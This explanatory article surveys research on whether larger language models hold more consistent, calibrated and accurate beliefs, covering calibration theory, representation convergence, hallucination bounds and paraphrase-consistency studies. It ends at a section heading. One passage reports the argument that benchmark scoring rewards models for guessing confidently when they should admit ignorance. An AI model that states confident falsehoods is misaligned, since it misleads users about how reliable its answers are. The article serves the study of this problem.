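# Epistemic coherence in language models: do beliefs become more consistent and more accurate with scale?

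## What it means for a language model's beliefs to be consistent, calibrated and true

Epistemic coherence is the degree to which the beliefs of a person or other system fit together. Someone who believes that both Canberra and Sydney are the capital of Australia has incoherent beliefs, however much else that person knows. Philosophers, statisticians and economists developed most of the vocabulary to describe human reasoners. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask whether larger models' beliefs are more consistent with one another, held with more appropriate confidence and more accurate.

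Bigger models get more questions right, which leaves them less room to contradict themselves. Suppose a model answers a set of yes/no questions in two wordings and gets 90% right in each. The two sets of answers can differ on at most 20% of the questions, because every disagreement requires one of the two answers to be wrong. At 99% right, the maximum is 2%. A study that reports only a drop in contradictions has therefore not shown that the model's beliefs have become more coherent, because higher accuracy alone could explain the drop.

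### How developers build a language model, and what "larger" means

A language model takes in a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Developers train models to do this through pre-training. They feed the model the start of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that really follows, and slightly adjust its parameters (the numbers its computations run on) so that the right token would get a higher probability next time. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. This procedure rewards predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true, and people write fiction, advertisements and mistakes.

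Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one prompt and people rate them. Developers then train the model towards the higher-rated answers, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict what raters like. Many current models also write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer.

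A language model's scale can mean its number of parameters, the amount of text it was trained on or the computation used to train it. These often increase together, but a newer model is not necessarily larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates from speed and price that GPT-4o is about an eighth of the size of its predecessor, GPT-4, though it cautions that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower training computation to OpenAI's concentration on post-training. A chart of consistency or accuracy across successive OpenAI models therefore reflects changes in data, post-training and reasoning as well as size.

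Outsiders usually cannot separate them, because the companies do not publish their models' sizes. GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model with an undisclosed parameter count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size.

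Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated models' parameter counts from their answers to factual questions. Nobody can deduce the founding year of an obscure university from general knowledge, so a model that gives it correctly must have stored it, and storage takes parameters. Li put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models of known size and fitted a line from the share of right answers to the parameter count. The fit is close, but the 90% band for any one model extends about threefold in either direction. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the code, dropped ambiguous questions, removed a scoring rule that inflated small models' scores, and got about 1.5 trillion. They concluded that the method depends heavily on its settings, and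 did not offer their own figure as the true one. In the original estimates, switching reasoning on raised Grok-4.20 from 110 billion to 540 billion parameters.

One of Li's findings did hold up in every variation that Benjamin and Lawrence tried. At a fixed number of parameters, open models have not improved at recalling obscure facts from one generation to the next. They have improved at reasoning and following instructions, often by a great deal. This matters for the study of belief because a model's knowledge and its ability to combine that knowledge may improve for different reasons, and comparing an old small model with a new large one mixes the two.

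The cleanest comparisons use open families, in which one developer publishes models of several sizes, built in similar ways at about the same time. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, and tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* treats them as a natural experiment for that reason. But a bigger model takes more computation to train on the same text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of parameters from that of computation.

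### The properties, and how they come apart

To measure beliefs in a language model, we can define a belief as a tendency to treat a statement as true. This working definition leaves open whether the model understands or experiences anything. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Consistency means giving the same answer to questions that mean the same thing. Coherence is broader and requires a set of beliefs to obey logic, or a set of credences to obey the rules of probability. For example, a model with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should have a credence of 0.3 that it won't.

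A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model discriminates if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. A model can discriminate perfectly without being calibrated. If it gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, a user could separate the two by confidence alone, but none of the answers it gives 90% confidence are right.

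A model that gives 50% to every yes/no question is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the right answers are "yes", even though its credences don't distinguish true statements from false ones. Its calibration also depends on which questions the test asks. For any two statements, exactly one of four descriptions is correct: both are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. If the test asks about all four descriptions, only a quarter of the right answers are "yes", so the model is no longer calibrated. Its credences are also inconsistent, because they add up to 2 and probability theory requires them to add up to 1.

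A model might believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it gives that answer in English and French, in essays and quizzes, and denies that Canberra is the capital, its answers are consistent and coherent but wrong. A model that is usually right can also be inconsistent. It might answer 95 out of 100 geography questions correctly, including that Peru is larger than Chile, and still agree in a separate conversation that Chile is larger than Peru.

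*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that testing calibration requires knowing the true outcomes, while testing coherence does not. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether their number is odd or even, but credences in the two possibilities should still add up to 1. Coherence tests can therefore be used on questions about the future or unsettled science, where the answers aren't known. However, they cannot detect beliefs that are false but consistent with each other.

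A belief can also be true by luck. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that knowledge requires more than true belief. *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), abridged from a 1981 book, states one further condition as "If p were not true, S would not believe that p", where S is the believer and p the statement. Another is that if p were true, S would believe it, even if circumstances were slightly different. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. Nozick borrows a case from Gilbert Harman in which a dictator is killed, the first newspaper editions report it, and later editions all falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and still believes the truth, but this belief does not track the truth because the denials would have changed the reader's mind too. Similarly, a language model's beliefs depend heavily on which texts it was trained on and how often they repeated a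 claim.

Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's condition as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The condition implies, awkwardly, that a man could know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would still believe he was not one. This is an objection to using the condition to define knowledge, but the condition is still a useful test for a model, because experimenters can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it.

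The last term, world model, means an internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change, which the model uses to make predictions. For example, researchers have recovered the position of the pieces in the board game Othello from the internal states of a model. A world model could explain why a system's beliefs cohere, since answers based on the same representation will tend to agree, even if that representation is wrong.

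### Measuring a belief

The obvious method is to ask, and to take the answer as the belief. This yields a yes or a no, with nothing in between, and the answer may change with the wording or from one attempt to the next. A finer measure uses token probabilities, the probabilities that the model's output layer gives to pieces of text. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists propose such a measure (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*). Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and divide by the total for assenting and dissenting together. In the simplest version:

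credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and the rest goes to evasions, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition deliberately allows the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to something other than 1, so that researchers can use it to detect this inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it measures only the beliefs a model's replies reveal, and that it fails for a model that lies.

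The remaining measures are stated confidence, actions and activations. Stated confidence is the probability a model writes out when asked. Actions include accepting a bet or recommending a medical test. Activations are the model's internal numbers, and a small classifier, called a probe, is trained on them to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. The measures may not all agree. For example, a model might state a 60% probability for an event and then turn down a bet on it at generous odds.

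Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well different behavioral measures of a model's beliefs agree. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who the hidden werewolf is in a party game, and which way a social-science experiment came out. Some prompts asked for a probability, but most asked for a decision. Assuming that a single hidden credence per case lay behind all of a model's responses, they inferred it from some responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the best of these models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models,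 which often required a higher credence before acting when the prompt framed the choice as a bet than when it framed the same stakes another way.

A model could pass this test even if all its beliefs were wrong, so accuracy alone does not explain the gain. But Smolin and Wilder order their models by a benchmark index, which is not a definite measure of size, and part of the gain may come from models reading the prompts more consistently. They also had two models reason about a case several times and then give probabilities. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write, so some of what looks like a model's belief is specific to one conversation.

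### Whether models have beliefs that ought to cohere

Training a language model to predict the next token might lead it to represent which statements are true, and whether it does is an empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein make this argument against critics who hold that language models have no beliefs to measure because they only predict tokens. They say these critics confuse what a system's training optimised with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in many matters because this helped them reproduce.

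Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model may represent the world, but question whether any of its representations are beliefs. They argue that beliefs differ from other representations in their standard of correctness. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective even if the confidence improves my cooking, whereas merely imagining it is not a mistake. The states inside a purely pre-trained model serve to predict text, so a state that predicts well succeeds whether or not it is true. Even a false world model would count as a success if it were simpler and captured the text better. On this argument, a base model has no beliefs. It also should not be required to be coherent, since it learns from writers who contradict one another, while a person learns from a world that contains no contradictions.

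If raters reward truthful answers during post-training, representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Coherence matters for anything that aims at truth, for a reason due to the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so that a lower total is better. A model that gives 0.6 to "it will rain" and 0.6 to "it will not rain" scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather. If it had given 0.5 to each, it would have scored 0.50. Joyce proved the general case: for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however things turn out.

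The argument is weakest where it relies on the idea that a state has a job. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. They also hold that training on text chosen for its truth could give a model beliefs, but training on text that merely happens to be true would not. Two models with identical parameters could then differ in whether they have beliefs, and no experiment on the models could detect the difference. For the study of scale, the argument is more useful as a warning that a model's contradictions are hard to diagnose. An assistant has learned from contradictory text and then been trained for truthfulness, so when it contradicts itself, an observer cannot tell whether it has failed to be coherent or succeeded in imitating the text. To separate the two, researchers need models trained from scratch on text whose contradictions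 they control.

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria, each a matter of degree, for when it is useful to call an internal representation a "belief". They avoid the question of purpose.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about statements the model should be able to judge, such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not "humans have free will". Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement, because other properties coincide with truth on any convenient list of statements. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When the list included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the score fell to between 40% and 60%.

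Coherence requires a model's measured beliefs to stay consistent when statements are reworded or combined. For example, the model should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same credence when the two halves are swapped. Coherence alone doesn't show that a measurement tracks what the model takes to be true, because a measurement of whether most Westerners believe a statement would be nearly as coherent.

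A model should also represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that the same method can read it. A representation that works for the sizes of numbers but fails for the locations of cities lacks uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time, in which the pattern marking truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They regard uniformity as the most pragmatic of their four criteria, because a model that tracked truth by separate means could still have beliefs in some sense, but an observer would struggle to read them systematically.

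To meet the use requirement, a model must rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If experimenters alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is represented as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief. If the advice stays the same, the probe may have found information that the model encodes but does not use.

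Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal evidence because they thought models' behaviour provided too little evidence of belief: models did not plan, and nobody could pay them for a correct bet. Smolin and Wilder's results with 16 prompts weaken that premise for the strongest models, whose decisions now vary enough, and regularly enough, for us to infer a credence from them. Behaviour is still not enough to determine whether the model stores that credence in one place or reassembles it for each question.

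## What theory predicts about coherence as models grow

One argument for expecting scale to bring coherence is that larger models predict text better, and their training score is best only when their probabilities match real frequencies. If that made a model's beliefs about the world calibrated, they would also be coherent, because true frequencies obey the rules of probability.

### Log loss and calibration about text

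During pre-training, developers score each prediction by its log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true frequency. To see that log loss is proper, suppose that "yes" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" the probability q has the expected loss

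L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected penalty is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is negative below q = 0.7, zero at 0.7 and positive above it, so the minimum is at q = 0.7. The same steps work for any frequency. Other plausible rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the rule would reward a forecaster for claiming certainty.

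Training pushes a language model towards the rate of error in its training text. Suppose that 70% of the documents containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.611. A model that gives it 0.99 would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.39.

A larger model can predict better by using more of the context. It might learn that atlases nearly always name Canberra as Australia's capital while careless forum posts do so only half the time, and so give Canberra a probability of 0.99 after one kind of text and 0.5 after the other. Both predictions are calibrated. Learning who makes the mistake may well involve representing the right answer somewhere, but log loss does not require the model to give that answer in every context. It also does not require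 a full picture of the world, since predicting the next token may need only part of the world's state.

Calibration about text does not guarantee coherence about the world. Suppose the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" is answered "yes" in 80% of the texts where it appears, and the same question about Sydney is answered "yes" in 35%, because different people ask the two questions. A perfect predictor of text would give "yes" those same probabilities. Read as credences, they add up to 1.15, although they should add up to at most 1 because Australia has only one capital. Each probability matches the frequency in the text, so changing either one to remove the inconsistency would increase the model's loss.

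Language models have recently been getting better at prediction quickly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the log loss of the company's base models on OpenAI code held out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

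These figures are a poor guide to calibration. Part of any loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, like the 0.611 that a perfect forecaster still has in the example, and OpenAI does not know how large that part is for its data. A model can also be calibrated and still predict badly, like one that gives 50% to every yes/no question. A fall in loss may therefore come entirely from knowing more rather than from better calibration, and counts of contradictions have the same ambiguity.

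Much of what has changed in chatbots also doesn't show up in loss. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of that period's progress to post-training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses are about 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The curve may look flat partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Even so, any conclusions from the scoring-rule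 argument apply only to base models.

### Do models converge on one picture of reality?

Another argument for scale goes beyond text. If the best way to predict many kinds of data is to represent the world that produced them, then models of different kinds should develop similar representations as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that this is happening, and that the models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

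Their main test compares vision models with language models. Each model turns an item, such as a photograph or its caption, into a long list of numbers. The lists from two models have different lengths and their numbers mean different things, so the lists can't be compared directly, but the distances between items can. For each photograph, the researchers find its nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, then count the overlap. If each model gives ten neighbours and three appear in both sets, the item scores 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all items.

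Huh and colleagues found that alignment between vision and language models rises as the models get larger. The highest value they reported was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap below 1 was noise or real disagreement.

Their explanation is that photographs and sentences are both projections of the same world. A representation that serves many tasks must satisfy many constraints, and the more constraints there are, the fewer representations satisfy them all. Larger models can search a wider range of solutions, so they are more likely to find one of the few that work. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the set they are likely to reach. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this reasoning to brains. If people also represent the same world, larger and more capable models should resemble human brain activity more closely.

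*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) later showed that similarity scores can rise with network width and depth even when the networks being compared have nothing in common. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which makes chance resemblance more likely under some measures. Deeper networks have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best-matching pair of layers has more chances to find a good match. The paper's correction shuffles which photograph goes with which caption to estimate the score that unrelated representations would get, then counts only the excess. After the correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

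*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a more favourable result. It separates the pattern of relations (which items connect to which) from the exact distances between items. The pattern of relations remained similar after correction, both across the whole set of items and among close neighbours, and generally became more similar as models grew. Agreement weakened substantially as the test required a closer match in distances. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that the choice of images can also raise or lower the alignment between vision and language models.

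Some convergence with scale has therefore survived the retests, in a weaker form than the original claim. It bears only indirectly on belief, because the test measures whether two models find the same things similar, and models that agree on this can still share a false belief. Two models may both represent Sydney and Canberra as similar and both take Sydney for the capital. Comparing vision models with language models guards against one kind of shared error, since a vision model has not read the same mistaken texts, but few of the beliefs people ask chatbots about are visible in photographs. The hypothesis also concerns agreement between models, whereas coherence is agreement among a single model's beliefs. Convergence could bear on coherence if a model with a single good representation of Australia used it for every question about Australia, but none of these studies tested that.

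### Coherent credences from text alone

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models from scratch on texts they had generated, so they could tell whether a model was incoherent or was faithfully imitating contradictory authors. They argue that training on text can be enough to produce a model that has coherent credences and revises them rationally, without an added module that enforces logic.

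Betz and Richardson's artificial language has 200 names and two relations, which work like "is lower than" and "is higher than". They made 60 collections of 100,000 texts each, simulating 15 authors for each collection. Every author had a consistent ranking of some of the names and wrote only what that ranking implied. The authors shared between 5% and 75% of the ranking and could disagree about the rest. Betz and Richardson trained a separate model on each collection, using the base version of Google's T5 language model design. To measure a credence, they hid the relation in a sentence such as "a is lower than b" and took the probability that the model gave to "is lower than".

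Pre-training did not produce coherent credences, even though every author was consistent. The models did give a statement and its negation credences that added up to 1. But their credence in a statement changed with the order in which they had read two others, and they broke the multiplication rule, which requires the probability of two statements together to be the same whichever comes first. In some models, more than 15% of the tests of transitivity failed. (If a is lower than b, and b lower than c, then a must be lower than c.)

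Betz and Richardson attribute this to pre-training combining different authors' claims sentence by sentence, as in a voting paradox. Suppose one author ranks three names a, b, c from lowest to highest, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. Two of the three put a below b, and two put b below c, but only one puts a below c. The test of transitivity requires a credence in "a is lower than c" of at least 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, but the claim's frequency in the texts is only 0.33.

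The example also shows that the transitivity test is stricter than probability theory. A reader who thought each author equally likely to be right would hold these credences, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and be coherent. Betz and Richardson say that transitivity is an additional condition. The failures of order and multiplication are more serious because no coherent reader could have them.

They then had each model train on its own writing. In each of 300 steps, the model started from statements it held with high credence, wrote texts continuing them, and trained on the sentences from its highest-scoring texts, mixed with some of the original ones. Violations of order, multiplication and transitivity all fell. Even after this training, when a model firmly disbelieved a statement, reading premises that logically implied the statement raised the model's credence in it, but often left that credence far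 below 1.

Self-training mattered again when the researchers introduced a statement that contradicted the authors' shared beliefs. Models that kept training on their own texts came to believe the statement and adjusted related credences, though only roughly as probability theory prescribes. Models that trained on the statement together with a fixed sample of their old beliefs ended up with uninformative credences, and their measured violations of transitivity more than quadrupled.

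Greater accuracy cannot easily explain these gains, since the artificial language describes nothing beyond the authors' opinions, so the experiment is unusually clean evidence that coherence can improve by itself. But all 60 models were the same size, so it is evidence about the effect of a kind of training, not of scale. It is also uncertain how far the result carries over to commercial models. Those models also train on text they have written, during reinforcement learning, but a grader selects that text for its outcome, whereas Betz and Richardson's models selected text by their own confidence.

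### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Calibration limits accuracy. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well must generate some false statements, even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the result by relating the generation of statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

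Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen errors. Any base model can take it. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise label it an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that, if V is the number of valid statements,

rate of falsehoods ≥ 2 × (share of the test labelled wrongly) − V/E − δ

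The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose there are 1,000 people who are equally likely to come up, each with one birthday among 365 dates. This gives 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Suppose also that the training text gives the birthdays of 800 of them and the model has learned these perfectly. For the other 200, it can only spread its probability evenly over the dates, so each pairing of a person with a date gets 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels the true birthdays of these 200 people as errors. It gets 20% of the valid half of the test wrong and none of the other half, for an overall error rate of 10%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a rate of falsehoods of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%.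 The actual rate is 200/1,000 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

In practice nobody can list the facts that a training text leaves out, but the facts it contains exactly once give an estimate of how often they will come up. If we remove a random mention of someone's birthday, the chance that the rest of the text no longer contains that birthday equals the share of birthday mentions that are not repeated elsewhere. If that share is 20%, about 20% of future mentions will concern birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated base model will state a false birthday about that often. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) concludes that, for realistic amounts of data, the share of once-seen facts and the degree of miscalibration essentially determine the rate of falsehoods.

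Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so better training reduces miscalibration, which is one way a model can avoid the bound. A model can also avoid it by answering "I don't know", but only by departing from its training text, where people seldom write that about a birthday. The bound matters only for arbitrary facts. Spelling and arithmetic follow rules, which a better model can learn well enough to make almost no errors.

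The birthday model's credence in each date is 1/365, which is coherent and, given its evidence, correct. The falsehood arises when it has to name one date, and it will probably name a different one if asked again. A model's answers can therefore contradict each other while its credences stay fully coherent, and an experimenter who sees only the answers will count this as inconsistency.

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". At 30% confidence, guessing has an expected score of 0.3, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore beats abstaining at any confidence above zero. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong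 answer loses 3 points, so guessing at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. The arithmetic is correct, but whether it explains how today's models behave depends on how strongly developers train towards such scores. Measuring calibration before and after post-training can test part of this explanation.

### Predictions to check

The arguments differ over what should improve with size, and over which evidence would count against them.

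| Argument | Expected as models grow | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss is proper | Base models' token probabilities match frequencies in text more closely. Credences in related statements may still conflict. | Large base models that remain badly calibrated about ordinary text |
| Huh and colleagues: convergence | Models agree more about which things are alike, and one model uses the same representation however a question is worded. | Agreement that disappears after correcting for size, or large models whose representation of a fact changes with the wording |
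| Betz and Richardson: self-training | Pre-training on authors who disagree leaves credences incoherent. Training on a model's own text reduces this, even at a fixed size. | Base models that become coherent through size alone |
| Kalai and colleagues: unavoidable falsehoods | Falsehoods about arbitrary facts decline as training text repeats more of them. Post-trained models guess when they should abstain. | Falsehoods that mostly concern facts the training text repeats often |

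OpenAI's models allow a further check, because their loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved since early 2026. If coherence follows from better prediction, it should have risen little in the earlier period, beyond what the models' higher accuracy explains, and much more in the later one. If it comes mainly from post-training, a large gain should already appear in the earlier period. That period is more informative, because prediction and post-training have been improving together since early 2026.

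## Whether answers agree across rewordings, related questions and repeated attempts

The simplest test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent is to ask it the same question in different words and count how often the answers match. Researchers can run this test on any chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's parameters or probabilities. But two right answers always match, so the test rewards accuracy as well as consistency.

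### The same question in different words

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, ran an early test of whether models give the same answer when a sentence is reworded. They gave models sentences with the last word missing, such as "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in". A model might complete the first with "Edinburgh" and the second with "London". The test covers 21,830 facts of 30 kinds, such as where someone died or which company makes a product, and for each kind the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

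Consistency rose slowly with size in LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. The 7-billion-parameter version was 67% consistent and 67% accurate, and the 65-billion-parameter version was 71% consistent and 75% accurate. Consistency therefore rose by about one percentage point with each doubling in size. Atlas, a model that looks up passages in Wikipedia before answering, reached 74% consistency and 80% accuracy with only 330 million parameters. Hagström and colleagues concluded that looking things up improves consistency far more efficiently than increasing model size does. They cautioned that the two families were trained on different texts and that the sentence-completion task suits Atlas's training better than LLaMA's.

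Some of the inconsistency came from the test itself. A few templates produced odd English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and every model was less consistent on facts with such wordings.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, without giving them a list of answers to choose from, on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). A language model rewrote each question several times, and two automatic checks discarded rewrites that changed its meaning. Five people then reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The tested models always produced their most probable next token, so any change in an answer came from the wording, not from chance.

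Their main measure is the mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings. They grade each answer as correct or incorrect, and the two factual benchmarks add a third grade, not attempted. The 13 models include six sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba that can answer directly or write out long reasoning first.

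| Qwen3 size (parameters) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
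| 32 billion | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

*Mismatch rates in percent, without / with long reasoning, from Faghih and colleagues.*

Averaged over the four benchmarks, mismatches become rarer as the models grow and when they reason at length. SimpleQA is an exception. No Qwen3 model got more than 5% of its questions right, so the mismatch rate there mostly reflects whether a model attempts an answer. Without reasoning, the smallest model declined to answer 90% of the questions and got none right, yet it had the lowest mismatch rate of the six. With reasoning, it attempted far more questions, almost always answered wrongly, and had three times the mismatch rate. Two different wrong answers also get the same grade, so a model that gives a different false date for each wording would have a mismatch rate of zero.

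The overall score can stay the same even when the grades on many individual questions change. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, answering without reasoning, got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right both in the original wording and by majority, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions. About 6% of the questions changed from correct to not correct, and about 6% changed the other way. The rest changed between incorrect and not attempted.

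Faulty rewordings may cause a good part of the inconsistency that remains in the strongest models. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with only the rewordings that a second, stronger model, GPT-5, also accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The smallest Qwen3 model did not improve. Paraphrase tests therefore probably understate how much consistency improves with size, because faulty rewordings account for a larger share of the mismatches in larger models.

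Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ConsistencyAI* that neither a model's size nor its recency predicts how consistent its answers are. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and housing costs, and repeated each request for 100 invented users whose ages, jobs and backgrounds matched the population of the United States. They scored how similar in meaning the responses to different users were. The average score was 0.86 out of 1, with xAI's Grok-4 highest at 0.91 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 0.67. Google's small Gemma 3n scored 0.88, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than the newer and more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5.

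The two studies measure different things. A request for five facts about gun control has many correct responses, so a model can give two users entirely different lists without contradicting itself. Some of the variation also came from models adapting to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave users under 21 simpler explanations of border security, with analogies such as showing a library card. Banyas and colleagues left the models' randomness at its default setting, whereas Faghih and colleagues removed it. To separate chance variation from differences between users, Banyas and colleagues asked each model the same thing 100 times for a single user. For 20 of the 25 models, responses to different users were less alike than responses to the same user, but the number fell to 14 when they compared only the people and organisations named in the responses. They ran this control on only one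 topic and one user, so it can't show how much of each model's score was due to chance.

ConsistencyAI's comparison across sizes is also weaker, because its models come from many companies and differ in training as well as size, whereas the six Qwen3 models belong to one family.

### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

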